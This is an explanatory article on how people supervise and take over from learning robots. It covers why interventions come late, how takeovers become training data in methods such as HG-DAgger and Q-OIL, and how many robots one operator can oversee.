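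In one case, a robot dropped a coffee capsule on the floor, mimed putting it into the machine, closed the lid and brewed plain water. People's reactions became more explicit with successive mistakes, from "Oh no" to remarks about what had gone wrong. But remarking on a mistake is different from overriding the robot, and the figures can't show how quickly anyone would have pressed a stop button.

An operator's skill also affects when they intervene. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention (2026)*, experienced operators gave an exploring robot more time to work alone and stepped in when they saw it fail or move inefficiently. One novice said afterwards that they could have intervened sooner, since the robot had not moved for some time.

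In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) measured what prompts people to intervene. Eight people supervised a simulated robot arm on three tasks, and the researchers recorded about 200,000 steps, roughly a fifth of them under human control. They used a separately trained program to estimate how promising the robot's situation was at each step. The quality of the robot's latest action hardly differed whether or not people took over, but they tended to take over after the situation had stopped improving or had got worse over a longer stretch.

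This is a sensible way to supervise a robot that fumbles with a peg, but it would be a poor defence against an arm moving smoothly towards somebody's head, because the arm makes steady progress until it hits them. The finding therefore supports leaving urgent stops to sensors and having people correct errors that can wait.

Trust in a robot may make people either slower or faster to intervene. Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, expect supervisors to wait longer as a robot improves, because they trust it to recover. But Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, report from their earlier work that people intervened sooner with a robot that appeared more competent, sometimes when it needed no correction. The settings may explain the difference. Wang and colleagues study people who guide a robot's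 arm by hand, whereas Zhu and colleagues have in mind a long session of watching, during which attention fades.

### How a correction becomes training data

Engineers can use takeovers to improve the robot. The simplest way to train a robot by example is to record a person doing the task and have a model copy her actions. But small errors lead the robot into situations she never showed it, where it makes larger errors. DAgger, a method from 2011, addresses this by having an expert say what to do in situations the robot has reached by itself. But the expert doesn't have full control, so she can't always see the results of her advice.

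HG-DAgger, from 2019, gives her that control. As Zhu and colleagues describe it, the cycle has four steps:

1. The robot carries out the task with its current model.
2. When the person sees a mistake, she takes over and steers until it is safe to hand back.
3. The software records each situation during her takeover and what she did in it.
4. Engineers retrain the model on the old and new recordings, and the robot tries again.

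Later systems record more than this. *Human-in-the-loop Online Rejection Sampling for Robotic Manipulation (2025)* logs takeovers at a higher rate than the robot's own movements, to capture fine motion, and filters out poor corrections before training. *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes (2026)* uses mixed reality to show the robot's planned motion over the real workspace, so that a person can take over before the error. The system also records the movement the robot would have made and pairs it with the person's correction, which gives the model a bad and a good answer to the same situation. The preview also gives the person more time to respond, since the first sign of trouble appears before the robot moves.

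### What late corrections teach

A robot learns the wrong lesson from a human takeover that comes too late. Zhu and colleagues give the example of a robot that drifts off its path towards a tree. If the expert takes control just before the robot would crash, the recording shows how to dodge a tree but not how to stay on the path.

They measured the effect on a simulated humanoid, with a software expert taking over because the body was too hard for people to control. They trained HG-DAgger on equal amounts of data with short, average and long takeover delays. Its score fell from 4,165 with short delays to 3,714 with average delays and 3,343 with long ones, a total loss of about 20%, and the share of runs that ended in failure roughly tripled. The expert's actions were equally good in each case, so the difference came from the timing of the takeovers.

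People supplied the corrections in three simulated driving tasks. The researchers had asked them to tolerate more error as the model improved, but they also sometimes took over late because they reacted slowly or waited to see whether the car would recover. Some takeovers came too late to prevent a crash.

In Zhu and colleagues' remedy, the expert rates each takeover afterwards, from 1 for a response to a minor mistake to 4 for one that came too late. Software then compares stretches of driving. If an expert took over at level 3, and an equally or more watchful expert let another stretch pass, the first stretch was probably worse. If an expert took over at level 1 and a distracted one let a stretch pass at level 3, the comparison is inconclusive, because the second stretch may have been just as bad. The software learns a penalty for each action from many such pairs, and the model learns to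 avoid actions with high penalties, even where no expert took over.

| Simulated task | Runs ending in a crash or off the road, HG-DAgger | With the new method |
|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 85% | 34% |
| Roundabout | 36% | 24% |
| Junction | 45% | 40% |

Part of the motorway gain came from extra recordings that nobody had supervised; without them, the rate was 50%. When rough guesses replaced the experts' own ratings, it was 58%, well below 85%. The difference was small on the junction task, where other cars often blocked the road. These results come from simple two-dimensional simulations, but the tree problem should apply to any robot that learns from takeovers.

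*GAINS (2026)* also addresses this difficulty in physical robots. It notes that robots with a high control rate take many steps before a person reacts, and that people are inconsistent about when they intervene. Its software estimates a range of possible outcomes for each action instead of a single average, then gives priority to actions whose bad outcomes are tolerable. Wang and colleagues found that knowing when a person reached for the robot helped software infer where she was about to move it, but added little about the exact position she wanted.

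### Corrections that are not worth copying

Teegavarapu and colleagues found that people's corrections during takeovers were often mediocre and scored worse than their prepared demonstrations. People also sometimes chose a different solution from the robot's, such as gripping an object from the left when the robot had begun to succeed from the right. A model that copies both may hesitate between them. *ROVE (2026)* likewise treats takeovers of humanoids as a mixture of good and bad data, and cites work in which a mismatch between the robot's pose and the operator's hand caused a sudden jump at takeover.

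Q-OIL treats a correction as a hint about what to try. The robot learns by trial and error. Its main reward is for completing the task, and it gets a small bonus for actions like those a person took during a takeover. The bonus matters less as the robot improves and people intervene less often.

A plain version of this scheme would favour the mistakes that made somebody step in, because learning by trial and error passes part of each reward back to the steps that led up to it. With a bonus of 0.1 and a discount of 0.99 per step, an action ten steps before the takeover would get credit of about 0.09. Q-OIL prevents this by keeping two estimates of how good an action is. One includes the bonus and guides what the robot tries next, while the other leaves it out and supplies the value passed back to earlier steps.

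With four people correcting simulated robots, Q-OIL beat five other methods. HG-DAgger learned somewhat but copied the flawed corrections too closely. On three tasks with a real arm and a single supervisor, Q-OIL's success rates were 10 to 50% higher than those of the alternatives, and it required almost 30% less human effort. Teegavarapu and colleagues also improved a large pretrained model on two-armed tasks. The robot put a bottle into a backpack's side pocket in 15 of 30 attempts, while the best alternative never did. It succeeded at pouring coffee beans in seven of ten attempts, compared with three of ten, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

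### How many robots one person can supervise

In the Q-OIL study, each person watched one robot at a time. HG-DAgger more or less requires this, because the person has to notice the robot's mistakes herself. One person can supervise several robots only if the robots detect their own problems and ask for help. ThriftyDAgger, a later relative of HG-DAgger, has the robot ask for help when a situation is unfamiliar or risky. *UniIntervene++ (2026)* has a software agent decide when to intervene, make the correction and hand control back, with human takeover as a backup.

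A simple formula gives an upper limit. If a robot works alone for an average time N and then needs a person for an average time H, she can serve at most

1 + N / H

robots. With 5 minutes of independent work and 30 seconds of help, the limit is 11. At that number she would be busy all the time and robots would often queue. With five robots, each needs her about 9% of the time, so when one asks for help there is roughly a one-in-three chance that she is already busy with another.

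Whether that wait is acceptable depends on what the robot is doing. A tidying robot can stand still for a minute holding a sock, but a robot losing its balance on the stairs can't wait, so it should not depend on her whatever the ratio. A long queue also delays each correction, so the recordings used for training show more recoveries and fewer ways to avoid the mistake.
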